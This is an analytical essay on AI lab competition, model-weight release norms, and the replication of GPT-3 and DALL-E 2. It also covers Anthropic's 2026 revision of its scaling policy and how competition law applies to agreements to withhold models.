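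Repetition makes cooperation easier. Askell and colleagues note that a prisoner's dilemma played many times can come to resemble an assurance game, because players can reward restraint and retaliate against a breach. With the numbers above, suppose that each lab responds to a rival's release by releasing in every later round. A lab that releases while the others hold back then gains 1 today and loses 1 in each round afterwards. It comes out ahead only if it values the next round less than half as much as the present one. AI developers do meet repeatedly, and rivals can see a release and respond to it. But they cannot easily see whether a company did enough testing first, and Askell and colleagues warn that unclear agreements leave no clear line between keeping and breaking them.

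### GPT-3 and the profit in withholding weights

OpenAI's release of GPT-3 fits neither game well. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Large models were expensive to run, so an API would make them available to smaller businesses. An API would also make it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI began with a private beta, reviewed every application before it went live, and said it would cut off customers who used the model for purposes such as harassment or spam.

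In September 2020 OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. Microsoft announced in its headline that it would "exclusively license" the model, while OpenAI's announcement that day stressed that API customers would keep their access. The exclusivity must therefore have covered something other than API access, most plausibly the right to build the model itself into a company's products.

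An exclusive licence is worth little if anyone can download the same model. Withholding the weights protected both the licence and OpenAI's API revenue, so what a release norm would have counted as restraint also served the company's commercial interests. OpenAI was still competing hard by selling access to its most powerful model.

The order of the three reasons does not prove that money mattered most to OpenAI. The company was also seriously concerned about controlling misuse, and it had staged the release of GPT-2 before it had a product to protect. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI again cited both the money and the ability to respond to misuse. Both motives favored the same decision, so we can't tell from it how much each mattered. A better test would be a case where safety required OpenAI to give up revenue.

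OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) offers some evidence that such conflicts were still rare. Customers strongly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow users' intentions, although the research behind it had begun as work on long-term safety. Rate limits, which OpenAI had introduced to curb spam and misleading content, also helped customers control their spending. A company does not need an agreement with its rivals to do safety work that makes its product more attractive. OpenAI added that "these synergies will not always occur", because more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate, delaying profits. Askell and colleagues' argument applies better to that situation than to the API of 2020.

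Some of OpenAI's competitors had similar reasons to keep their weights private. AI21 Labs sold access to Jurassic-1 through an API, with a free tier that attracted customers without giving the model away. Nvidia published the code for training its Megatron language model but not the trained model. The code gave people a reason to train their own models on Nvidia's chips, which some of them would not have needed to do if Nvidia had released its own.

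Competition for researchers, by contrast, encouraged companies to publish. Even those that kept their weights secret usually published their models' design and training settings, partly because researchers want credit for their work and prefer employers that let them publish. These details helped outsiders build comparable models, which reduced the companies' lead.

These incentives cast doubt on the idea that labs faced a prisoner's dilemma over releasing model weights. If publishing weights had been every lab's best move, OpenAI and Google should have published theirs. Solaiman found instead that the most powerful models were becoming more closed. A rule against publishing the weights of large models would have done little harm to a company that sold access to its models.

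### Google before and after ChatGPT

Labs seem to have raced more to release products than to release weights. Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, months before OpenAI launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. The paper *LaMDA* (2022) describes versions with up to 137 billion parameters and reports that further training improved safety and factual accuracy, but it also discusses the remaining problems at length. When LaMDA played Mount Everest, for instance, about 30% of its responses contained facts that the researchers could not trace to a known source. The paper calls the model "not the final version" and presents the work as a recipe for eventually making products, but announces no decision about release.

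In December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT became popular, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent Alphabet, and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, answered that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried that Google's chatbot would give answers that sounded right but were wrong. By contrast, Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, said that ethical concerns were the most important reason for withholding the language models she knew about, and that everyone in her management chain worried about misuse.

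In both accounts, Google had more to lose from a bad release than a smaller rival did. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for more than two years by then. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a lab does better to release if its rival has released. Google instead withheld both LaMDA and the larger PaLM. Its reputation seems to have made holding back the better choice whatever OpenAI did. Askell and colleagues thought this kind of market pressure would be weak in AI, but for a time it was strong enough to restrain a leading developer.

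ChatGPT weakened the voluntary release norms by making delay look like a competitive disadvantage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) interviewed six current and former Google and Meta employees, who described pressure to move faster and possibly to sweep safety concerns aside. Meta staff had circulated memos urging the company to speed up its approval process for AI. Citing The New York Times, the newspaper also reported that Google had issued a "code red" over launching AI products and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms.

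This is what the theory of a race predicts, and it is the best evidence for that theory from the period. But it rests on a handful of interviews, some of them anonymous, and on a proposal for faster reviews, which does not show that Google dropped any particular safeguard. It is also consistent with both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab in either game will rush just as readily once a rival has moved. To distinguish them, one would need to know whether Google would have released LaMDA early if it had been confident that OpenAI would wait, which was never tested.

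Google changed course about six months after the companies' joint statement and seven months after the Stanford proposal. The rush to compete after ChatGPT therefore came too late to explain why nobody turned those texts into rules in the summer of 2022, but it can explain why 2023 was a poor time to ask companies to revive them.

### Developers who wanted openness

EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience had different aims in releasing their models. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B so that academics and independent researchers could study a large language model, and hoped this would speed up research on AI safety. Meta complained in its paper on OPT-175B that restricted access had kept researchers from learning how such models work and from reducing their bias and toxicity. BigScience released BLOOM so that more than a few industrial labs could fully use these models.

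These developers thought wider access was the responsible choice. They would have considered an agreement to withhold weights a bad outcome even if every other developer had kept it, so it did not offer the shared gain that Askell and colleagues' argument requires. Assurances that rivals would comply could not have changed their minds. A penalty could have changed their conduct, but they would have seen it as a burden imposed on them, not as help in reaching an outcome they wanted.

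Openness was more valuable to labs like Meta when other labs withheld their models. If Google and OpenAI had published their weights, Meta would have had less reason to build OPT. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game, because each player gains by doing what the others do not. Askell and colleagues set such games aside in a footnote, noting that trust has the reverse effect in them, since a player who is more confident that others will cooperate has less reason to cooperate. If closed labs had reliably followed a norm of withholding, they would therefore have strengthened the case for an open alternative, as long as some group could afford to build one.

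Meta also had commercial interests, and its stated motives for releasing OPT may not have been its only ones. Its staff felt the pressure of ChatGPT too. But even if its motives had been purely commercial, Meta would have had little reason to support a norm that protected its competitors' API businesses, because it did not sell access to a language model itself.

At least one lab voluntarily matched a competitor's restraint. While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, AI21 Labs had trained a similar model. AI21 did not think the risks justified the delay, but it followed OpenAI's schedule, citing "respect for our colleagues who have thought hard about these issues". Nobody could have punished AI21 for publishing sooner. This looks more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, and it suggests that a norm could sometimes spread by example. However, the delay lasted only months, and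 neither company was yet selling GPT-2 as a product.

Developers had different incentives between 2020 and 2022. OpenAI gained by keeping its weights and selling access, Google for a while preferred to offer neither weights nor access, and EleutherAI wanted to give the weights away. A single penalty or promise would therefore have affected each of them differently. Competition made it harder to agree on when to launch products, but none of the three proposals tried to regulate launch timing. For the release of weights, disagreement over what counted as responsible was the bigger obstacle.

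### Anthropic's pause commitment

In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy. This voluntary framework tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic would pause a model's development and deployment if the model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready. The policy was a purer test of restraint under competition because a pause, unlike withholding weights, would lose the company revenue and time.

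On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused and others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

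Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition. Its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

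The original promise was also less firm than many people had thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* on the blog of the AI policy organisation GovAI, trace an escape clause back to the first version of the policy, from 2023. At that point it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. The commitment had always depended to some extent on what rivals did, and it came to depend on them more even before 2026.

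In Williams and Freund's reading, the starting point changed most. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and allow itself to weaken them if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained the catastrophic risk, it will delay its own highly capable model to match their safeguards. If it is clearly ahead of all competitors, it will delay the model until it can make such a case itself.

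These promises are close to a strategy for the assurance game, in which a lab will wait if it is confident that the others will. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to keep them. They also reflect how much Anthropic thinks it would lose by waiting alone. In the example above, if the value of holding back alone falls from 1 to −5, a lab must be more than 87.5% sure that its rival will wait before it does the same, up from 50%. Requiring strong evidence about every relevant competitor is similarly demanding, and perhaps no real situation will ever meet that test, in which case the promises would never make Anthropic wait.

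Anthropic kept the voluntary safeguards it could maintain regardless of what other labs did, and gave up those it expected to become burdensome. In May 2025 it had introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, alone and at what it called reasonable cost, and its new policy commits it to maintaining them. It also promised to report publicly on its models' risks at regular intervals and to publish a list of safety goals, though it does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

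Critics worried more about the change's effect on trust than about the reasoning behind it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some had concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. This loss of trust is damaging in an assurance game, because each lab's willingness to wait depends on what it expects the others to do. Askell and colleagues had warned that when one side loses trust, the other tends to lose it too.

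Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, but later accepted it with reservations. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted others to act, and that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use the decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger a costly delay. They preferred that the company say honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it would not keep.

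That preference is reasonable, though it concedes most of what sceptics of voluntary norms had argued. Anthropic had written the pause commitment itself and publicly defended it for more than two years, yet could still remove it by publishing a new version. Semafor reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation. Williams and Freund argued that a company that blames a collective-action problem should push harder for rules that bind everyone, and they thought Anthropic had so far done less than its own argument required.

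## Open replications of withheld models

A lab that withholds a model cannot stop another group from training a comparable one and publishing the weights. If such replication is quick and cheap, a norm of withholding achieves little, even when every lab that accepts it complies. OpenAI withheld the weights of two prominent models in this period, the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. The table lists both, along with the main alternatives that other groups released.

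| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | API customers only, from June 2020 |
| March 2021 | GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Anyone |
| June 2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | Anyone |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | Anyone |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | Approved researchers, for non-commercial use |
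| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | Anyone, under a RAIL licence |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | 130 billion | Approved applicants |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | About 3.5 billion | Users admitted from a waiting list, without the weights |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI and academic partners | About 1 billion | Anyone, under a RAIL licence |

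The smaller open models could already replace some of what OpenAI sold. According to EleutherAI (2021), GPT-J performed about as well as Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered through its API. Anyone who wanted a model of that size could therefore download one about a year after GPT-3 appeared. The full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was much harder to match.

### From GPT-3 to OPT-175B

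Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of reports published by Rethink Priorities in late 2022, examines how GPT-3's capabilities spread. Cottier built a database of nine models, including GPT-3, recording what each cost, how many people worked on it and what its developer published. He drew on the developers' papers, estimates of training computation from the research group Epoch, and correspondence with people who built the models. Many of his figures are judgements, so he gave ranges that he was 90% confident contained the true value.

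Cottier counted a model as a replication if a group trained it from scratch with the same architecture as the original and it scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. He called the 2% threshold somewhat arbitrary. By this definition, Meta was the first group to set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeed, when it published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper.

Outside researchers waited almost two years for the weights of a model the size of GPT-3, but other leading labs caught up much faster. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months, by December 2020. It published nothing about Gopher for another year and did not release the weights.

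| Cottier's estimate, with 90% range | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million (5–33 million) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing cost including trials and failures | $49 million (15–130 million) | $6 million (4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run cost Meta about a seventh as much, mainly because Meta used a newer generation of Nvidia chips. The estimates that include trials are weaker because they rest on Cottier's intuition and one expert's opinion about how much computing a project uses before its final run. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) estimate in *OPT* that their whole project emitted roughly twice as much carbon as the main run. If computing costs rose in the same proportion, Meta spent closer to $3.5 million than $6 million.

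Even at the lower price, few groups could afford to try. Cottier estimated that only a handful of leading labs had the skill to replicate GPT-3 by May 2022 on a computing budget of $2 million. He thought four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it with $10 million, because they could afford more mistakes. He was 85% confident that no university, independent group or very small company had produced a comparable model by itself.

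### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Google gave the group free use of its specialised chips, but VentureBeat reported that EleutherAI did not think these would be enough to train a GPT-3-size model in under two years. In January 2021 the group announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, which would supply the hardware for free. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, try to make a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

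A global chip shortage then delayed the hardware. By mid-2021 EleutherAI had code that could handle 175 billion parameters, but nothing to run it on at that scale. The cluster the group eventually used had 96 Nvidia A100 chips (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B*). Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips of the same type.

That difference largely explains why EleutherAI built a smaller model. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. EleutherAI's chips each performed 117 trillion operations a second, so its cluster would have needed about 320 uninterrupted days to do the same amount of work. Meta's chips each reached up to 147 trillion, and at that rate its larger cluster would have needed 25 days. In practice Meta took longer, because hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months.

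Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that computing power had limited the team more than talent. But talent soon became a problem too. EleutherAI recalls that after the February 2022 release, many of its leaders left for paid work, some at OpenAI and Stability AI and others at a new company, Conjecture. By the end of the year, GPT-NeoX-20B had gone from being the largest freely available language model to tying with two others for sixth largest. Since other groups were now releasing large models, EleutherAI turned to researching them.

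### What OpenAI's papers and secrets were worth

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights, training code and dataset, but its paper disclosed the model's design and hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Finding good values by trial and error means training many models, which EleutherAI could not afford at 20 billion parameters. Black and colleagues therefore started from the published values and chose a learning rate between those for OpenAI's 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models.

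Cottier estimated that publishing all the hyperparameters saves a replicator 8% of its total computing cost, with a range of 1% to 20%. For GPT-3 this came to about $440,000. He thought publishing them had shortened EleutherAI's project by two weeks, though possibly not at all.

The withheld code mattered more, at least to EleutherAI. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published it, GPT-NeoX-20B would have come out two months sooner (with a range of one to six months), but OPT-175B only two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). Meta had more experienced engineers, so it lost less time writing its own code. Cottier estimated that the lack of a suitable dataset delayed EleutherAI by four weeks. These are informed guesses with wide ranges, but even the upper ends add up to months, so secrecy about code and data explains only part of the two-year gap. He considered access to computing power the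 largest obstacle and expertise the second largest.

Gated release kept GPT-3's weights private but still showed every other lab that such a model worked and was worth building. That knowledge probably helped the strongest competitors more than any technical detail. Cottier's best guess was that it brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He could not separate the effect of the paper from that of inside knowledge or publicity, but he noted that excitement about GPT-3 grew sharply only when people began posting API results on Twitter.

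Replicators also helped one another. EleutherAI built its own dataset, the Pile, because OpenAI would not share GPT-3's training data. Meta then used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B, and AI21 Labs told EleutherAI that it had trained its commercial model Jurassic-1 on it. EleutherAI, Meta, BigScience and AI21 all used Nvidia's published code for training large models. Cottier called this a diffusion cascade, in which each published dataset or tool makes the next model easier to build. A norm that covered only finished weights would not have restricted the sharing of these datasets and tools.

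### How good the replicas were

It is doubtful whether Meta's OPT-175B replicated GPT-3. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests without worked examples, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. It fell further behind when the models were given a few examples. Cottier calculated that its accuracy was about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, which was right at his threshold for a replication.

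In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall, but he left the original text unchanged for lack of time. *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* similarly calls both models "failures" to some extent, because they did not match the results in OpenAI's paper despite being as large.

If OPT-175B does not count, the delay was longer than 23 months. As of 15 November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model uncontroversially better than it. He thought the closest candidate, GLM-130B, was probably better, but people had to apply for its weights. "Uncontroversially better" is a stricter test than "equally good", so this does not date the first true equivalent, but it suggests that 23 months is toward the low end of the possible range.

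### OPT-175B and BLOOM as releases

Meta published weights for OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters but restricted the largest, OPT-175B. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for access under a licence that ruled out commercial use. The stated aim was to study the model's limitations before companies deployed it widely. This was close to the middle step of Stanford's proposal, which gave access to approved applicants, except that Meta approved them without an outside board.

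Zhang and colleagues presented the release of their code, training log and weights as part of following the Partnership on AI's recommendations for individual researchers. They also thanked Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, two of the Stanford proposers, for discussions about responsible release. So Meta knew of the norms and did not openly defy them. A developer could reasonably cite the Partnership's call for transparency to support sharing a model that a competitor had withheld.

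The replica also came with fewer safeguards. OPT-175B was more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text, and its developers chose not to apply known methods for reducing toxicity because they mainly wanted to replicate GPT-3. They called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". The application process and the licence were therefore the main protections against misuse, and neither applied in the same way to the smaller models, which anyone could download.

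BigScience let anyone download BLOOM, a model that could write in 46 languages and 13 programming languages according to the model card reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023). *BLOOM* (2022) describes the model's RAIL licence as a balance between open access and responsible use. BigScience had no commercial reason to restrict access further, and French public research agencies provided about €3 million of computing.

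### Why one release is enough

Once a group publishes a model's weights, everyone has access to them, even if other developers withhold their own versions. Suppose *n* groups can build a certain model, and each independently releases it with probability *p*. The chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten groups that each have a 10% chance of releasing the model, that chance is about 65%. To lower it to 10%, a norm would have to reduce each group's chance to about 1%.

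Cottier estimated that roughly ten developers built models comparable to GPT-3 between May 2020 and August 2022. Of these developers, Meta, BigScience and the Tsinghua group each gave outsiders some access to the weights.

The formula assumes that all the groups were equally willing to release, which they were not. If nine of the ten would never release and the tenth certainly will, the average probability is still 10%, but a release is certain. A norm of withholding therefore keeps a model from the public only if even the developer most committed to openness follows it. The formula also assumes that the groups decided independently, but restraint by some developers made others, such as Meta, keener to release.

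The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and the effects are the same whoever takes it. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value with some error, and these errors are at least partly independent. Each member acts if their own estimate is positive, so the action happens whenever the highest estimate is positive. The highest of many estimates is likely to be too high, so the group will act too often even though nobody in it is selfish or unusually careless.

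For example, suppose that releasing a model would be harmful, with a true value of −1.28, and that labs' estimates are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 1. Each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release would do good, so with ten labs the chance of a release is again 65%. If each lab compensated by releasing only when its estimate was above 1.03, the chance would fall back to 10%. If the labs instead averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance would be about 1 in 40,000.

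This is a good argument for a body where developers can compare evidence before anyone publishes, but it fits the events of 2020 to 2022 less well. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience had heard the case for withholding and rejected it, partly because they valued wider access more. Averaging estimates corrects mistakes when developers share a goal, but it cannot settle a disagreement about the goal itself. The theory also does not show that any of these releases was harmful. If publishing GPT-J did more good than harm, it was better that a single overcautious lab could not block it.

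### Whether replication made release norms pointless

For language models, the record mostly counts against this claim. Outsiders had neither GPT-3's weights nor an open equivalent for at least 23 months, compared with nine months for the staged release of GPT-2. A delay of that length could have made a norm meant to buy time worth having, provided that someone used the time, but a norm meant to keep a capability private permanently would have failed.

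The replicators were also few and easy to identify, so they could have been approached or put under conditions. Meta, then called Facebook, had been a founding member of the Partnership on AI, and BigScience depended on a public supercomputer. Since OpenAI's paper and publicity had encouraged other labs to build similar models, a norm covering what developers disclosed as well as the weights could have slowed replication. Researchers would have given up a good deal of openness for a delay of perhaps some months.

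Image models are much better evidence for the claim. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights four and a half months later, on 22 August. Training Stable Diffusion took about a sixth as much computation as training GPT-3, on newer chips that were up to six times more efficient, so the run may have been around 36 times cheaper. At that price, a start-up could build an open alternative to a withheld image model, while only a large company or a publicly funded project could do the same for a language model.

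Stable Diffusion was developed largely in parallel with DALL-E 2, so it was not strictly a copy. Academic researchers had published its method in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, so four and a half months understates how long the work took. This weakens the case for a norm of withholding, because the open alternative was coming whatever OpenAI did.

OpenAI had also supplied some of the parts for these replications. Stable Diffusion interprets users' descriptions with a component of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 for matching images to text. EleutherAI's account of that year describes an even quicker reuse of CLIP. On 19 July, OpenAI published image generators that it apparently considered safe because they could draw only the fixed categories in a research dataset. Within six days, a member of the EleutherAI community had found a way to steer them with CLIP, so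 that people could get an image of anything they could describe. The images were clearly worse than those from the best withheld models, but the system ran on a free online service. A developer assessing the risk of one release could hardly have foreseen every combination with other people's models.

OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September 2022, five weeks after the open model Stable Diffusion came out. OpenAI credited improvements to its safety systems, and it had been admitting more users for months, so competition from Stable Diffusion was at most one of the reasons. By then the waiting list no longer kept image generation away from people who wanted to misuse it, because they could use Stable Diffusion instead.

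Falling costs were also making language models easier to replicate. In March 2022, DeepMind research showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated that a developer who followed its advice could match GPT-3 with about 15 billion parameters and a third of the computation. He put the cost of renting the computing at less than $1 million, under a tenth of his estimate for OpenAI's original run. He expected around 20 more developers to build such models by August 2024, and each additional developer would make it harder for a norm to prevent every release.

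The 2022 proposals also came at a bad time. Meta published OPT-175B fifteen days before Stanford proposed its review board, and BigScience released BLOOM about six weeks after the companies' joint statement. A norm against publishing models of GPT-3's size would have been out of date almost as soon as anyone agreed to it. A norm for the next, more powerful generation could still have had some effect, because no outside group had yet matched Google's PaLM. Replication limited how long a norm could keep a capability from the public, but it does not explain why developers failed to agree even on a temporary delay.

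### Open-weight models in late 2026

By December 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the strongest publicly available models by some months, compared with about two years for GPT-3. They were further behind the leading labs' best models, which had not been released. Withheld capabilities now reach the public sooner, which leaves less time for testing or preparing defences.

The best open-weight models are also Chinese, so an agreement among American labs would not cover their developers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes how widely American companies have adopted these models, drawing on a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. According to that report, start-ups and large companies alike choose them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Its examples include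 Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

The chairmen consider this a security risk and warn that companies would need years to remove the models later. They recommend barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. But they also want the United States to develop its own open models, which would mean more American developers publishing weights.

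## Competition law and agreements to withhold a model

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, exists largely to stop rival companies from agreeing to charge customers more or offer them less. A binding release norm that required developers to withhold models could amount to such an agreement, so competition law is one possible reason nobody wrote one between 2020 and 2022.

### Article 101 and the Sherman Act

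The EU's main rule is Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition. An informal understanding counts as an agreement, and an agreement can break the rule even if the companies never carry it out. The rule also applies to foreign companies with customers in the EU, including American AI developers.

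The European Commission, which enforces the rule, usually has to examine how an agreement affects competition. It can skip that step if the agreement is harmful enough by nature to count as a by-object infringement. Agreements to fix prices or limit production are typical examples.

Companies can defend a restrictive agreement under Article 101(3) if it meets four conditions. The agreement must bring real benefits, such as better or safer products, and give consumers a fair share of them. It must restrict competition no more than those benefits require and must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

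A company that breaks Article 101 risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and people who lost money can sue it. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) points out that these claims can far exceed the fine. At the time, a British lawsuit was seeking £14 billion from Mastercard on behalf of 46 million consumers, although the Commission had not fined the company. The case later settled for £200 million.

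In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives agreements to limit output as the classic example. The per se rule is even stricter than the EU's by-object category, because a company in the EU can try to claim an exemption.

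The Sherman Act allows criminal fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for an individual, though prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for price-fixing and similar cartels. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a court found that an agreement between AI companies had made a $20 monthly subscription worth 10% less, a million subscribers would have lost $24 million in a year, and the companies would owe them $72 million for that year's losses.

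Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies' lawyers could not count on more lenient treatment, although Felstead thinks a court might grant it because the risks could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing from the companies.

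### Why advice was safer than a ban

Hua, a competition lawyer, and Belfield, a policy researcher, were affiliated with Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In spring 2021, around the time of the Partnership on AI's white paper, they published an article examining how fourteen possible forms of cooperation between AI companies would fare under EU law. These included norms for publishing research and releasing technology.

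Whether Article 101 applies to a release norm depends partly on who sets the norm. The article covers agreements between companies, so it probably does not apply to a journal's publication policy or to NeurIPS's requirement for impact statements, but it can apply to norms that competitors agree on through a body such as the Partnership on AI.

Whether a norm is lawful also depends on what developers are expected to do. The Partnership was then considering a guide for researchers to assess their own work, a pool of experts to advise on difficult cases, and guidance on internal reviews. Hua and Belfield thought voluntary help of this kind would usually be lawful, for the same reasons as a voluntary technical standard. Even an influential standard generally falls outside Article 101 if companies are free to ignore it, all affected competitors can help write it, the process is transparent, and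 everyone can use the standard on fair terms.

The Partnership met most of these conditions. Its standards were non-binding, it published them online, and it consulted the public. But outsiders could not easily tell how it reached its decisions, and it had no formal voting system. Hua and Belfield suggested that it publish a guide to the process.

Norms that would require developers to withhold research or products raised much greater concern. Companies might sign a contract to follow such norms, or a body like the Partnership on AI might have to approve each release. Either arrangement could be an agreement between competitors to limit output, and so a by-object infringement, even if everyone involved wanted to prevent harm. Companies could also abuse these arrangements. Because "potentially dangerous" has no precise definition, an influential member could push for one that blocked a rival's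 product and spared its own.

In principle, developers could then ask for an exemption under Article 101(3). The Commission generally treats safety as a benefit to consumers, so an agreement that kept a model away from criminals could meet the first condition. It would have more trouble with the others:

- **No unnecessary restriction.** Developers would have to show that nothing milder than a ban would work. They might instead have given access only to trusted people, or published the work with the most dangerous parts removed.
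- **A fair share for consumers.** The benefits to consumers must outweigh the lost competition. People can measure the emissions of a car or the battery life of a fire alarm, but would struggle to measure the harm that a withheld model would have caused.
- **Continued competition.** If most of the industry adopted the norm, outsiders would need to be able to find out exactly what it required, or it could shut them out of the market.

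Hua and Belfield advised developers to prefer voluntary guidance, and to choose the least restrictive measure if they needed something stronger. They did not regard competition law as "an insurmountable obstacle" to cooperation on safety, but the form of cooperation they thought carried the least legal risk left each company free to decline, which a binding norm could not do.

The proposals of 2021 and 2022 mostly did not cross this line. Stanford's proposed review board, for example, would have advised developers and left the final decision to them. An agreement among developers to obey the board would have been closer to the approval scheme that Hua and Belfield warned about. A binding version of the Stanford group's plan to widen access in steps would have been easier to defend than a complete ban, because researchers could have used the model before the public could.

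An agreement never to publish weights would have been harder to defend if companies selling API access had written it, because they would have been agreeing to suppress free alternatives to their own products. Regulators would have had good reason to ask whether the agreement was really about safety.

### Whether the law prevented a binding norm

Competition law can explain the absence of a binding norm only if such a norm required an agreement between rivals, that agreement risked breaking the law, and the risk deterred developers who would otherwise have made it.

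A norm did not always require an agreement between rivals. A conference, funder or government could have imposed a norm, or a developer could have hired an independent reviewer and publicly promised to accept its verdict. Hua and Belfield considered outside audits lawful as long as the auditor did not pass commercially sensitive information between competitors. A company could also independently decide to follow another's example, as AI21 Labs did when it matched OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, and such a decision is not an agreement.

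Conferences and funders had little power over the largest developers, and a company could abandon its own promise. Without a new law, the companies would have needed to bind one another by contract.

A contract to withhold a model faced a serious legal risk, though its extent was uncertain. Hua and Belfield wrote that a ban on releases "may" infringe Article 101 by object. Much would have depended on how dangerous the models were, how long the restriction lasted, and whether researchers could still get access. An agreement to delay one model by a month for testing would have been easier to justify than a permanent ban on publishing weights.

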